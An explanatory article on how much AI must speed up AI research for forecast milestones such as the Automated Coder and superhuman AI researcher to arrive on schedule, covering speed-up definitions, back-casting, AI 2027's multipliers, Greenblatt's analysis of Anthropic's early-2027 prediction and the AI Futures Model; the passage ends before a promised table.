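# How much AI must speed up AI research for forecast milestones to arrive on time

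## What AI research acceleration means and which milestones it is measured against

AI research acceleration is the use of AI systems to speed up AI research. Developers, the companies that train the largest AI models, use their current models to write code, run experiments and analyse results as they build the next ones. Many forecasts of when AI will match or surpass human experts depend on how much AI speeds up research. A forecaster who expects AI to double the pace of progress will predict an earlier date for the same milestone than one who expects the pace of the past few years to continue.

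AI helps with some parts of AI research far more than others. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing and debugging code), running experiments, and analysing results. Programs that write software have improved quickly and many programmers use them daily, but there is still little data on how well AI can oversee a large training run. A claim that AI makes research "twice as fast" may therefore refer to one coding task, a whole team of engineers, or the rate at which finished models improve, and these speedups can differ severalfold.

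### Five kinds of speed-up

The table separates five quantities that writers often call by the same name. The last column gives invented values of all five for one imaginary developer, based on the assumptions below.

| Quantity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task speed-up | How many times faster a person finishes a given task with AI help than without it | 20x |
| Coding uplift | The factor by which AI raises the effective output of a developer's software engineers | 10x |
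| Researcher uplift | The factor by which AI raises a researcher's total output, coding and everything else included | 1.8x |
| Software progress multiplier | The rate of algorithmic progress with AI help, divided by the rate without it | 1.35x |
| Overall acceleration | The current rate of capability gains divided by the rate in a named reference period, whatever the cause | 1.17x |

The speed-up drops from 20 to 10 because AI leaves some of the coding untouched. Suppose AI makes 95% of the engineers' work 20 times faster and does nothing for the other 5%, perhaps because it consists of debugging old, badly documented systems. That 5% now takes slightly more time than the other 95%. In real companies, engineers also lose time reviewing the AI's code and fixing its mistakes. Because of such frictions, Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how directly good benchmark results translate into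 productivity. People also tend to give AI the tasks it does well, so a speed-up measured on those tasks will overstate the gain for the team.

Coding uplift can be measured as a multiplier on engineers' speed or on their number. Making every engineer ten times faster speeds up work more than hiring ten times as many engineers, because people working in parallel duplicate effort and wait for one another. In the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, the speed multiplier is roughly the square root of the headcount multiplier, so engineers who each work 10 times faster count for about as much as a staff 100 times larger.

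### From faster coding to faster research

Researchers also read, think, argue about results and wait for experiments to finish. A standard way to allow for this is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to explain why adding processors speeds up a program less than one might hope. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the remainder stays as it was, the whole becomes

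1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Let coding take half of a researcher's time and become 10 times faster. The other half still takes 0.5 of the original time, the coding now takes 0.05, and the whole job is 1/(0.5 + 0.05) = 1.8 times faster. Coding that is 100 times faster brings the figure only to 1.98, and instantaneous coding brings it to 2. The time share matters more than the speed here: if coding took 80% of the researcher's time, the same tenfold gain would make the whole job about 3.6 times faster.

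Amdahl's law assumes that the researcher keeps doing the same mix of work. But when AI makes coding faster, a researcher might test variants that were previously too much trouble, or build a tool to inspect the results. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities of AI systems, allows for this with a Cobb-Douglas function, a formula economists use for goods that need more than one input. It gives a researcher uplift of U = M^β, where M is the coding speed-up and β is the share of time spent coding. If β is one half, an eightfold coding speed-up gives an uplift of the square root of 8, or about 2.8, compared with under 1.8 under Amdahl's law.

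METR assumes that AI speeds up only coding, and calls this assumption pessimistic. But its formula is generous in another respect, because fast enough coding would multiply research output without limit, even if nobody had better ideas about what to code. For moderate speed-ups, the truth probably lies between the two formulas. The gap between them grows as coding gets faster, and when coding is 100x faster they give about 2x and 10x.

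### From faster research to more capable models

Algorithmic progress means finding methods that reach a given level of performance with less computing power, or "compute". Researchers need chips to run the experiments that find these methods. A team that designs twice as many experiments for the same number of chips has to make them smaller or run some of them later. Forecasters call this the compute bottleneck, and it is the main reason the software progress multiplier is usually smaller than researcher uplift. The table assumes that labour and experiment compute contribute equally, in another Cobb-Douglas function, so 1.8 times the labour with unchanged compute gives a software progress multiplier of the square root of 1.8, or about 1.35.

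Diminishing returns reduce the effect further over time. The easier improvements tend to come first, so the same amount of extra research effort produces less extra progress later on. The AI Futures Project overlooked this in its *AI 2027* timelines model, which implied that permanently doubling research speed would permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency, but has since corrected the error.

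The last step requires a common scale for better algorithms and more compute, and forecasters use effective compute. METR defined its growth in a pilot survey of forecasters that it ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. Under that definition, the growth in effective compute between two models is the factor by which a team would have had to increase compute to match the later model using the earlier model's algorithms, with about three months to adapt them. If the later model used twice the compute, and its algorithms needed half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute grew fourfold.

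The two factors multiply, so their growth rates add. Imagine that in a normal year training compute grows fourfold and software efficiency also grows fourfold. Effective compute then grows 16-fold, which is four doublings, two from each source. Now double the rate of software progress and leave hardware alone. Software supplies four doublings, compute still supplies two, and the year brings six doublings where it used to bring four. Overall progress is 1.5 times as fast. In general,

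overall acceleration = 1 + software share × (software progress multiplier − 1).

If software accounts for half of AI progress, the imaginary developer's 1.35-fold speedup in software progress becomes a 1.17-fold speedup in overall progress. Using the METR formula for researcher uplift, two steps earlier, would have given about 1.39, more than doubling the gain. The one-half share is an assumption. In most of the AI Futures Project's simulations, software accounts for the majority of progress towards highly capable AI. With a share of three quarters, doubling the speed of software progress would make overall progress 1.75 times as fast.

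Effective compute can't be measured directly, so METR's survey relied on a hypothetical panel of experts who would judge whether two models were equally good. Measurements of actual progress tend to use benchmarks instead, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, so that models tested on different but overlapping sets of benchmarks can be compared. AECI is Anthropic's version of it. Acceleration is measured by comparing the number of points gained each year. A developer whose models gained 10 points in one year and 20 in the next would show an overall acceleration of 2x. The same figure applies to effective compute only if a point on the index corresponds to the same number of doublings of effective compute throughout the range.

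### Faster than when, and because of what

An acceleration figure has no definite meaning without a reference period. For example, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) looks at METR's time horizon, which is the length of task (in the time a skilled person needs) that an AI completes with a given reliability. The time horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. The 2025 pace was thus about 1.4 times the 2024 pace and nearly 1.6 times the long-run pace, and these two figures differ only because they use different reference periods.

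Two reference periods matter especially for comparing forecasts with evidence. The first is the six years from the beginning of 2018 to the beginning of 2024. Forecasters in METR's survey estimated the chance of a "3X" acceleration, which METR defined as two years with as much growth in effective compute as those six. The second, from March 2024 to October 2025, is the baseline in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which put the company's current pace at around twice the pace in that period, according to the passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

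These multiples use different baselines, so they can't be compared without a conversion. According to the online essay *METR Time Horizons*, progress on the ECI became roughly twice as fast in early 2024. If effective compute sped up in the same way, 2x against the later baseline would be about 4x against the earlier one, and the survey's 3x threshold would be 1.5x against the later one. METR also describes that threshold informally as fitting the three years from before ChatGPT to GPT-5 into every year. This is a harder test than the formal definition because those three years include much of the faster period.

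Overall acceleration also includes faster progress from any cause, such as buying more chips, hiring more people or finding a new training method. AI-attributable acceleration is only the part that comes from using AI in research. The two are easy to confuse, as the faster progress of 2024 shows. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the AI Futures Project's forecasts, thought a likely explanation was that companies had begun to scale up reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding successful attempts. He expected those gains to run into limits as reinforcement learning came to dominate training compute, whereas a speed-up from AI doing research could lead to further speed-ups.

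Separating AI's contribution from other causes of acceleration requires estimating how fast the developer would have moved without AI, a rate that nobody observes. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates an AI-driven pace of 1.7x from METR's overall figure of about 2x for Anthropic and its guess that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. The result depends on whether the 80% is applied to the extra pace, which would give 1.8x, or to the doubling on a logarithmic scale, which gives 1.74x and is closer to the paper's number.

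Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model estimate that they are, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, published in The Indian Express, reports this estimate alongside a measured 1.9x increase in the growth rate of benchmark scores. The losses along the chain could account for much of the gap, but the two figures also use different baselines. The employees compared themselves with a world that has no AI tools, while the 1.9x compares Anthropic with its own past, when its researchers already had some.

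### The milestones

Forecasters predict when AI will reach particular levels of ability, and the definitions used most often below come from the AI Futures Project. The first level is the Automated Coder (AC). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as an AI good enough that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The company might still do better with both. The AI Futures Project's formal definition also requires the AI to match the human coders while using no more than 5% of the project's compute.

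Older forecasts often refer to a "superhuman coder", which is a much harder target. This system must be as productive as a project with 30 copies of each of its coders, if every copy were as good as the project's best coder and worked 30 times faster.

Even with an AC, a laboratory must still decide what to build. Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right lessons from them. A laboratory might have 200 ideas but only enough chips for ten experiments this month. A researcher with good taste picks ten that teach the team a great deal, and can tell whether a gain in a small model is likely to survive in a large one. AI already has some of this ability. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment by Wen and others in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.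 But choosing between two finished proposals is much easier than setting a laboratory's direction.

The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) combines both skills and can do all of AI research at least as well as the best people. Lifland and colleagues describe it as roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. *AI 2027* also required the automated researchers to be 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous, so "SAR" dates from before and after the 2025 model refer to different milestones.

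The remaining two milestones concern general ability. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work. For example, one system could draft a merger contract, audit a bank and design a bridge as well as leading specialists in each field. The AI Futures Project's test is whether the system, with a large technology company's resources and three months of preparation, could fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States.

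A superintelligent system must outperform the best human by twice as much as the best human outperforms the median professional, across virtually all cognitive tasks. If the median translator scored 50 on some scale of skill and the best scored 80, a superintelligent system would need to score 140. The AI Futures Project calls its conversion from research ability to general ability very rough, so evidence about research speed bears more directly on the dates for AC and SAR than on those for TED-AI and superintelligence.

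## Working backwards from a forecast date to the speed-up it requires

Back-casting starts with a milestone and a forecast date and solves for the speed-up needed to reach the milestone by then. Most forecasters do the reverse, estimating how fast research will go and then working out a date. If someone predicts that AI will be able to do all of AI research by the end of 2028, a back-cast gives the pace that research would have to reach in 2027 and 2028. Anyone can then compare that pace with the actual pace.

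The calculation needs an estimate of how far away the milestone is, measured in years of progress at an ordinary pace. A calendar year at 2x covers two of those years, and six months at 4x covers another two. If m(t) is the multiplier at time t, T is the number of calendar years available and Y is the number of ordinary years still needed, then

∫₀ᵀ m(t) dt = Y

and the average multiplier is Y/T.

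Suppose a milestone is four years away at the ordinary pace of research, but the forecast date is two years away. The multiplier must then average 2x. It probably won't jump to 2x on the first day. If it starts at 1x and grows exponentially, it has to reach about 1.9x after one year and 3.5x after two. That gives 1.4 years of progress in the first year and 2.6 in the second.

Most of the progress already has to come in the second year, and a slow start leaves even more for that year. If the multiplier is still 1x at the end of the first year, the second year has to produce three years of progress at the ordinary rate. The multiplier then has to average 3x over that year, and if it grows exponentially, it has to reach about 6.7x by the end.

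The 2x in this example is the overall acceleration. If hardware keeps improving at its usual rate and software accounts for half of progress, the software progress multiplier has to average 3x. The estimate of Y matters just as much. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* equates an ordinary year with roughly a tenfold increase in effective compute, which would make four ordinary years a 10,000-fold increase. But nobody knows how much effective compute a given milestone needs. If a forecaster thinks the milestone in this example is eight ordinary years away, the overall acceleration has to average 4x to meet the same date.

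A back-cast shows what else someone must believe in order to believe a forecast date. It isn't evidence that research will progress as fast as the date requires, since the same arithmetic works for any date, however implausible. It also gives only the total progress needed by that date. To say how much should have happened by next spring, a forecaster must also assume how the pace of progress changes over time.

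### The multipliers in *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain whose models take over more and more of its research. With its Agent-1 model, OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would without AI assistants, according to a passage quoted on Hacker News. A summary of *AI 2027* on the Effective Altruism Forum gives a speed-up of 10x by mid-2027, after Agent-2 and Agent-3 arrive.

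In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assign software progress multipliers to milestones. They use SAR in its older sense, with 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers. A superintelligent AI researcher has the same advantages in speed and numbers, and its lead over the company's best human researcher is twice that person's lead over the median researcher.

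| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Software progress multiplier | Median years to the next milestone with humans only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5x | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 instead |
| SAR | August 2027 | 25x | 19 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250x | 95 |
| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000x | – |

The last column assumes a fixed number of researchers and a fixed supply of chips. The gaps lengthen partly because those researchers would run out of easy improvements. The multipliers account for the compute bottleneck but not for these diminishing returns, which the human-only years already include.

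Kokotajlo and Lifland ran the calculation forwards. They estimated the years of research and the multipliers, then simulated the dates, but the same identity connects the numbers. The multiplier climbs from 5x to 25x over the gap and averages about 10x, so four years of human research take about five months, the time from March to August in the scenario. Their median for the next gap is 0.3 years, which requires an average multiplier of over 60x to complete 19 years of research. The final gap requires nearly 600x to complete 95 years of research in about two months.

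The 5x for a superhuman coder comes from estimates of how very fast coding would save time or compute. Today, if a company gave its most important project all its chips instead of a fifth of them, the project might speed up by only 1.5x, because the chips would sit idle while the team wrote code. With almost instant coding, the project could go about five times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that being able to concentrate chips in this way would speed up the company as a whole by 1.5x to 3x. They multiplied this by 1.2x to 2x for running smaller experiments, another 1.2x to 2x for catching bugs and stopping failed runs early, and 1.1x to 1.5x for more elaborate experiments. They then reduced the result by up to a fifth because copies of one AI would share blind spots. This gave 5.8x, which they lowered to 5x and called a guess.

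When Kokotajlo and Lifland extended this list to the SAR, they got 417x and rejected it as too high. For their second method, they imagined every employee working 30 times faster with the same chips, and so with a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thought. The median answer in an informal poll of six AI safety researchers was that research with a tenth of the compute would go at 60% of its present speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland reduced this to 40% for frontier developers, whose work needs more compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. Thirty times 22% is about 7x. (The formula in their footnote gives 26%, or nearly 8x.) They multiplied by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the company's best researcher, then lowered the result to 26x to account for lack of diversity.

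For the third method, Kokotajlo and Lifland used a survey in which five current or former employees of frontier AI companies imagined having 30 copies of each colleague, all working 30 times faster. The respondents expected overall progress to speed up by between 1.5x and 20x, with a typical answer of 5x. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the typical answer to convert it from overall progress to software progress, then multiplied by 2.5 to account for higher skill, arriving at 24x.

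Kokotajlo and Lifland described the agreement between 26x and 24x as surprising, and settled on 25x. But both methods use the same factor of 2.5, which comes from a survey of eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The median friend thought that a company staffed entirely by its best people would do research 6.25 times as fast as one staffed by its median people. A real company already has some of its best people, so Kokotajlo and Lifland took the square root, which is 2.5. The two larger multipliers also depend on this survey. Respondents put the gap in research taste alone at 3.25x, and two such gaps multiply to about 10x, which raises 25x to 250x. Multiplying by a further 8, a factor chosen by judgment, gives 2,000x.

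The 5x figure has a different weakness. It comes from the kind of list that gave an implausible answer for the next milestone, and Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that this is a reason to think the figure is too high. But they also left out any help a superhuman coder would give with choosing experiments, which could make it too low.

Their dates are correspondingly uncertain. If a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, their median date for superintelligence was April 2028, four months after the scenario's date, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to beyond 2100. Most of the team expected that coder to arrive later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, and reports that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028. The AI Futures Project later replaced the whole model, and the December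 2025 version predicted full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one did, largely because it assumed smaller speed-ups before that point.

### Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had described such a system as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and available in millions of copies running 10 to 100 times faster than people. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (late 2025), Ryan Greenblatt worked out what would have to happen for the forecast to come true.

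Greenblatt took powerful AI to mean AI that could run AI research with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as human researchers would. It could also do nearly all the remote scientific work of any one company in most of the relevant fields, and nearly all white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. He will consider Anthropic's prediction false if AI clearly can't do any of this by the start of July 2027. He assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, although its statements ranged from "we expect" to "could emerge as soon as".

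Anthropic had published almost no intermediate predictions. Amodei had forecast that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025, but AI can write a large share of code while raising productivity only slightly. So Greenblatt based his trajectory on *AI 2027*, which he thought was close to Anthropic's view. He placed powerful AI halfway between the scenario's superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and an AI that can do any remote job, a point the scenario reaches in September 2027. He also judged that the real world in October 2025 was about four months behind the scenario, at its June 2025 level. The scenario takes 27 months to get from that level to powerful AI. Greenblatt took Anthropic's date to be March 2027, which left 17 months, so he shortened the scenario's timeline to about 60% of its original length and adjusted the details by judgment.

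| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3x | Completes tasks of about 1.5 hours half the time |
| March 2026 | 1.8x | Usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3x | Usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5x | Usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | Engineering automated | Does all or virtually all research engineering |
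| February 2027 | Research automated | Does all or virtually all AI research |
| March 2027 | – | Meets the definition of powerful AI |

A task's length is the time it would take an engineer who has the right skills but doesn't already know the code. By September, an AI with some supervision could do a junior research engineer's job, though it would still fail at many tasks that the best engineers finish in a week.

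The speed-ups in the table are for coding, broadly defined to include engineers' meetings and design work. Greenblatt estimated that making engineers 10 times faster might make AI progress only about 70% faster. If so, the 11 months to September 2026 would bring less than 1.6 years of progress at the ordinary rate, even if engineers worked 5 times faster throughout. Any remaining progress would have to happen in the last six months. He used larger multipliers for the path than he himself expected, because he thought Anthropic expected a faster takeoff than he did.

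Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, mainly because the path to it required a sharp break from existing trends. On that path, AI goes from one-day tasks in March to two-week tasks in June, a roughly tenfold increase in three months, so the time horizon doubles in less than a month. In the comments on *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* on the forum LessWrong, Greenblatt said he expected a doubling time of about 5.5 months. One commenter argued for 3.45 months, based partly on AI's gold-medal performances at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Even at that rate, the horizon would reach only about three days by December 2026, when AI would be doing all research engineering on this path.

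In *AIs will greatly change research engineering within AI*, Greenblatt argued against one defence of the date, that AI will accelerate research well before it automates engineering. He gave a 15% chance that AIs able to complete 8-hour tasks somewhat reliably would more than double the pace of overall progress. He also considered a major algorithmic breakthrough, but thought trend-breaking ones happened about once a decade. The date could also hold if time horizons started doubling faster and faster by themselves, but almost all of that effect would have to arrive within the next two doublings.

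He had more sympathy for a less formal argument. AI had gone from barely being able to write software on its own to doing it fairly well in about 18 months, so another 18 months might be enough to make the remaining progress. The trend in time horizons also covered only a short period, and someone might have noticed it only because it happened to look smooth. For these reasons he gave a 15% chance that AI would be making engineers more than 10 times as productive by the end of 2026.

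But he thought the prediction would probably fail even if AI had automated engineering by then. METR compares AI with good engineers on tidy tasks, while full automation requires beating the best engineers at the hardest, messiest ones. He expected a long tail of skills that AI would be slow to learn, and thought automated engineering might come one to four years before powerful AI. His median forecast for December 2026 was a 1.75x speed-up for engineers, close to what the path required in March.

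Greenblatt has since changed his mind about part of this. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he wrote that he expected progress in 2026 to be a good deal faster than in 2025, whereas he had previously expected it to be slightly slower. He had also thought that AI's time horizon would be about 4 times longer on certain easily checked programming tasks than on METR's tasks, but it now appeared to be about 20 times longer. These changes seem to weaken his argument from trends more than his argument about the last skills to be automated, since much of research is hard to check.

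He had also said in advance that he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 to about 15% if June 2026 matched the path, with engineers about 3 times faster and AI usually finishing tasks of several weeks. The largest speed-ups would still lie ahead, and he doubted they would follow in time.

### Forecasts of a threefold acceleration

METR's August 2025 survey fixed both the speed-up and the deadline, and asked forecasters how likely it was that two years of 3x acceleration would occur before 2029. To meet that deadline, the two years would have to begin no later than January 2027.

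The 3x is an average, so a speed-up that grows exponentially from the 2018–2024 pace would have to reach about 6.7x by the end. But if the pace had already doubled in early 2024, as the benchmark record suggests, the speed-up could start at 2x and would have to reach only about 4.3x.

Eight people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20%. Ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in general forecasting competitions, gave 8%. Both groups thought that physical compute was unlikely to accelerate sharply, and that improvements made after a model's initial training were the most likely to speed up.

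METR then asked how the answers would change if AI passed certain tests. If AI outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median more than doubled to 18%, while the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5%. Beating people on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that take about a day, would have changed either group's forecasts little, since many participants already expected it by 2027. The experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

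These probabilities are fragile because the participants disagreed by orders of magnitude on several questions, and METR describes the survey as a pilot whose experts don't represent the field. Only one of the eight had a doctorate in computer science.

The groups differed most over the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, which it chose as signs that society was changing very quickly. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when told to assume a threefold acceleration, but the estimates remained far apart even with a tenfold one. The experts generally took 3x to imply artificial general intelligence, which they expected to transform energy use. The superforecasters disagreed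 about whether it did, and thought that physical limits and human intervention would prevent most of the damage.

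## Models that extrapolate coding speed-up to full coding automation

The AI Futures Model uses estimates of what AI can do today and how quickly it is improving to forecast when a milestone will arrive, whereas a back-cast starts with a date and works out the speed-up needed to meet it. The AI Futures Project released the model in December 2025 to replace the ones behind *AI 2027*. Some of its inputs come from data and the rest are guesses, so the project runs it many times with different values and looks at the spread of results.

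Each simulation goes through three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding, and the stage ends with the Automated Coder (AC). In the second, AI's research taste improves until it becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). In the third, AI researchers build their own successors. The equations stay the same throughout, but the most important factor shifts from faster coding to better research taste.

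### Automating coding

The December version estimated when the AC would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizon to a length sufficient for an AC. It tied the horizon to effective compute instead of calendar time, because the trend over time could slow if developers can't keep adding chips and staff at the present rate, or speed up if AI's help makes research faster. If each doubling of the horizon takes a certain increase in effective compute, the AC's date depends on how soon the leading developer reaches the amount needed for that horizon.

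The model also estimates how much AI helps before coding is fully automated. It treats coding as many different tasks, and the share that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The forecaster's estimate of present coding uplift fixes one point on the curve, and the AC fixes another. More of one task can't easily make up for less of another. For example, extra tests don't help if nobody has written the program. The tasks AI does worst therefore limit the engineers' total output.

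Faster engineers also need chips for their experiments. In simplified form, the model combines coding labour L, measured as speed, with experiment compute C to give the rate X at which a company gets through experiments:

X = (a·C^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight a sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. At ρ = 0 the function becomes Cobb-Douglas, under which enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. The AI Futures Project's median for ρ is about −0.15, according to Thomas Kwa's February 2026 METR note, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*.

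The small negative number makes little difference when the speed-up is small. If labour and compute have equal weights and the company gets no more chips, engineers who are 10 times faster can run about 2.9 times as many experiments, compared with 3.2 under Cobb-Douglas. Engineers who are 100 times faster can run 6.8 times as many, compared with 10. Even infinitely fast engineers could raise the number of experiments only about 100-fold.

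The model multiplies X by research taste to get total research effort, and then applies diminishing returns.

These details pushed the forecast back by years. With median inputs from Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if time horizons grew ever faster. The new model predicted December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those five years to AI helping less before the milestone, partly because the new model adds diminishing returns.

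The old model also gave higher speed-ups than the new one between the present and the superhuman coder. It interpolated the speed-up on a logarithmic scale, so an AI halfway to the milestone, in orders of magnitude of effective compute, had the geometric mean of today's speed-up and the milestone's. If AI speeds up research 1.1x today and 5x at the milestone, the speed-up at the halfway point is about 2.3x. The new model calculates the speed-up from the tasks AI can do. A bug in the old code caused about half of the difference between the two models' speed-ups.

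Three changes each added about a year to the forecast: counting experiment compute as an input, expecting slower growth in chips and staff, and revising estimates, mostly of the time horizon trend. Early speed-ups have a large effect because they compound. A company that already gets a 2x speed-up from its AI will take less time to build AI that gives it a 3x speed-up.

Corrections to the model changed the authors' views more than new evidence about AI did, and more corrections may follow. Lifland had forecast a superhuman coder for 2030, later than the old model's date of December 2028, because he expected the model to contain mistakes. He now thinks 2030 was the better forecast. His current forecast is again later than the model's, but by a smaller margin.

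### Automating research taste, and the feedback that follows

The time from an AC to a SAR depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's taste already is, and how fast that taste improves. The model places AI's taste on a scale of human researchers. Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo now assume that a top researcher gets about 4 times as much value from each experiment as the median one. Brendan Halstead, who wrote the August 2026 update with them, assumes 4.35 times.

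They disagree more about how quickly AI climbs the scale as effective compute grows. Lifland sets the model's parameter for this at 2.3, Halstead at 2.69 and Kokotajlo at 3, where a higher number means a faster climb. The December estimate was based on how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other skills. Lifland raised his figure from 2.1 after seeing unpublished work by P-Zero Research, which tests AI's research taste. Halstead reports that in P-Zero's preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers. This is some evidence for a short second stage, but many of a laboratory's decisions can't be checked for months.

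In the third stage, better AI researchers produce still better AI researchers. The AI Futures Project considers whether improvements in taste could keep this process accelerating without more chips or faster coding. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, but good ideas become harder to find. With Lifland's median inputs in December, the growing difficulty of finding ideas slightly outweighed the gains from better taste, and each doubling of the research speed-up took 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, the doublings got shorter instead. In the *AI 2027* model with median inputs, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last.

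Progress can still be very fast without this kind of acceleration, because the company keeps buying chips. Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow an AC within three years, compared with 43% in the model. His estimate is higher mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

### Why time horizon was a weak anchor

In early 2026, the time horizon trend again moved the forecast dates earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the AC went from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. After METR had improved its test suite and added new models, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5.

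Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon at 80% reliability that he requires for an AC from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, this change alone brings the AC forward by about six months.

He had worried about this threshold in December, asking whether an AC would need a horizon of one month or 100 years. Those values are about ten doublings apart, so even at four months per doubling, choosing between them moves the date by more than three years. It also isn't clear that any finite horizon corresponds to an AC.

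The shape of the trend matters even more. If AI will eventually outperform people on coding tasks of any length, its horizon must at some point become infinite, which can't happen on a steady exponential. The preferred curve is therefore one on which each doubling is easier than the last. But nobody knows how much easier, and Kwa found that varying this input moved the AC from 2028 to 2049. In Kokotajlo's case, assuming a plain exponential delayed the AC by five years, to 2034. With a four-month doubling time, the plain exponential gave 2030.

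The measurements also have problems. Kokotajlo noted that METR tended to time more skilled people on the longer tasks, and that getting better at some tasks could shorten a model's measured horizon. Longer tasks also cost much more to build and to test on people. He thought coding uplift would be a far better trend to extrapolate if someone measured it every six months.

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had decided to use uplift anyway. It kept time horizon as one of three ways to estimate when the AC will arrive, but gave uplift the most weight. In the uplift method, the forecaster enters the present uplift, its growth rate, and an assumption about how the difficulty of coding tasks varies. These inputs determine the curve of automated tasks, and the AC arrives when AI can do the full range of tasks well enough to replace the human engineers. The forecaster no longer has to choose a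 time horizon for the AC.

The third method uses revenue. The leading developer's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which has been rising by about 15 points a year. The authors extend this relationship to guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an AC. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year, but they expect a slowdown and use a current rate of 5x to 7x a year. Revenue is easy to measure but only loosely connected to coding ability. A company can earn more by moving chips from research to serving customers, with no improvement in its AI.

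The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident because he had guessed the inputs before seeing the results. But this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts, because all three methods use the same model of how effective compute will grow, and an error in that model would move every date. The authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that suited their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from a simplified uplift model before he chose his.

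They also check their forecasts by comparing events with *AI 2027*. In August they judged that the world was moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on what they measured. For this purpose they place the AC at the start of 2027 in the scenario, 21 months after publication. At 75% of the pace those 21 months become 28, and the AC arrives in mid-2027. At 60% it arrives in early 2028. Kokotajlo moved his own date a month earlier because of this comparison. However, these dates depend on the scenario having the right trajectory, and the sharp acceleration it predicts for later could fail to happen even if progress has kept up so far.

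### A forecast from three numbers

The August update includes a simplified uplift model that a reader can work out by hand. It assumes that coding uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. The 1 comes off because an uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help at all. If u is the present uplift, A is the uplift at which an AC arrives, and d is the doubling time in months, then

months until AC = d × log₂((A − 1)/(u − 1))

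Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20x when the AC arrives. The doubling time applies to uplift minus 1, which must grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so counting from mid-August 2026, the AC would arrive in May 2028. Uplift would reach 3x in January 2027, 5x in June 2027, 9x in November 2027 and 17x in April 2028. More than half of the total increase would come in the last five months.

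The table changes one number at a time and leaves the other two at Kokotajlo's medians.

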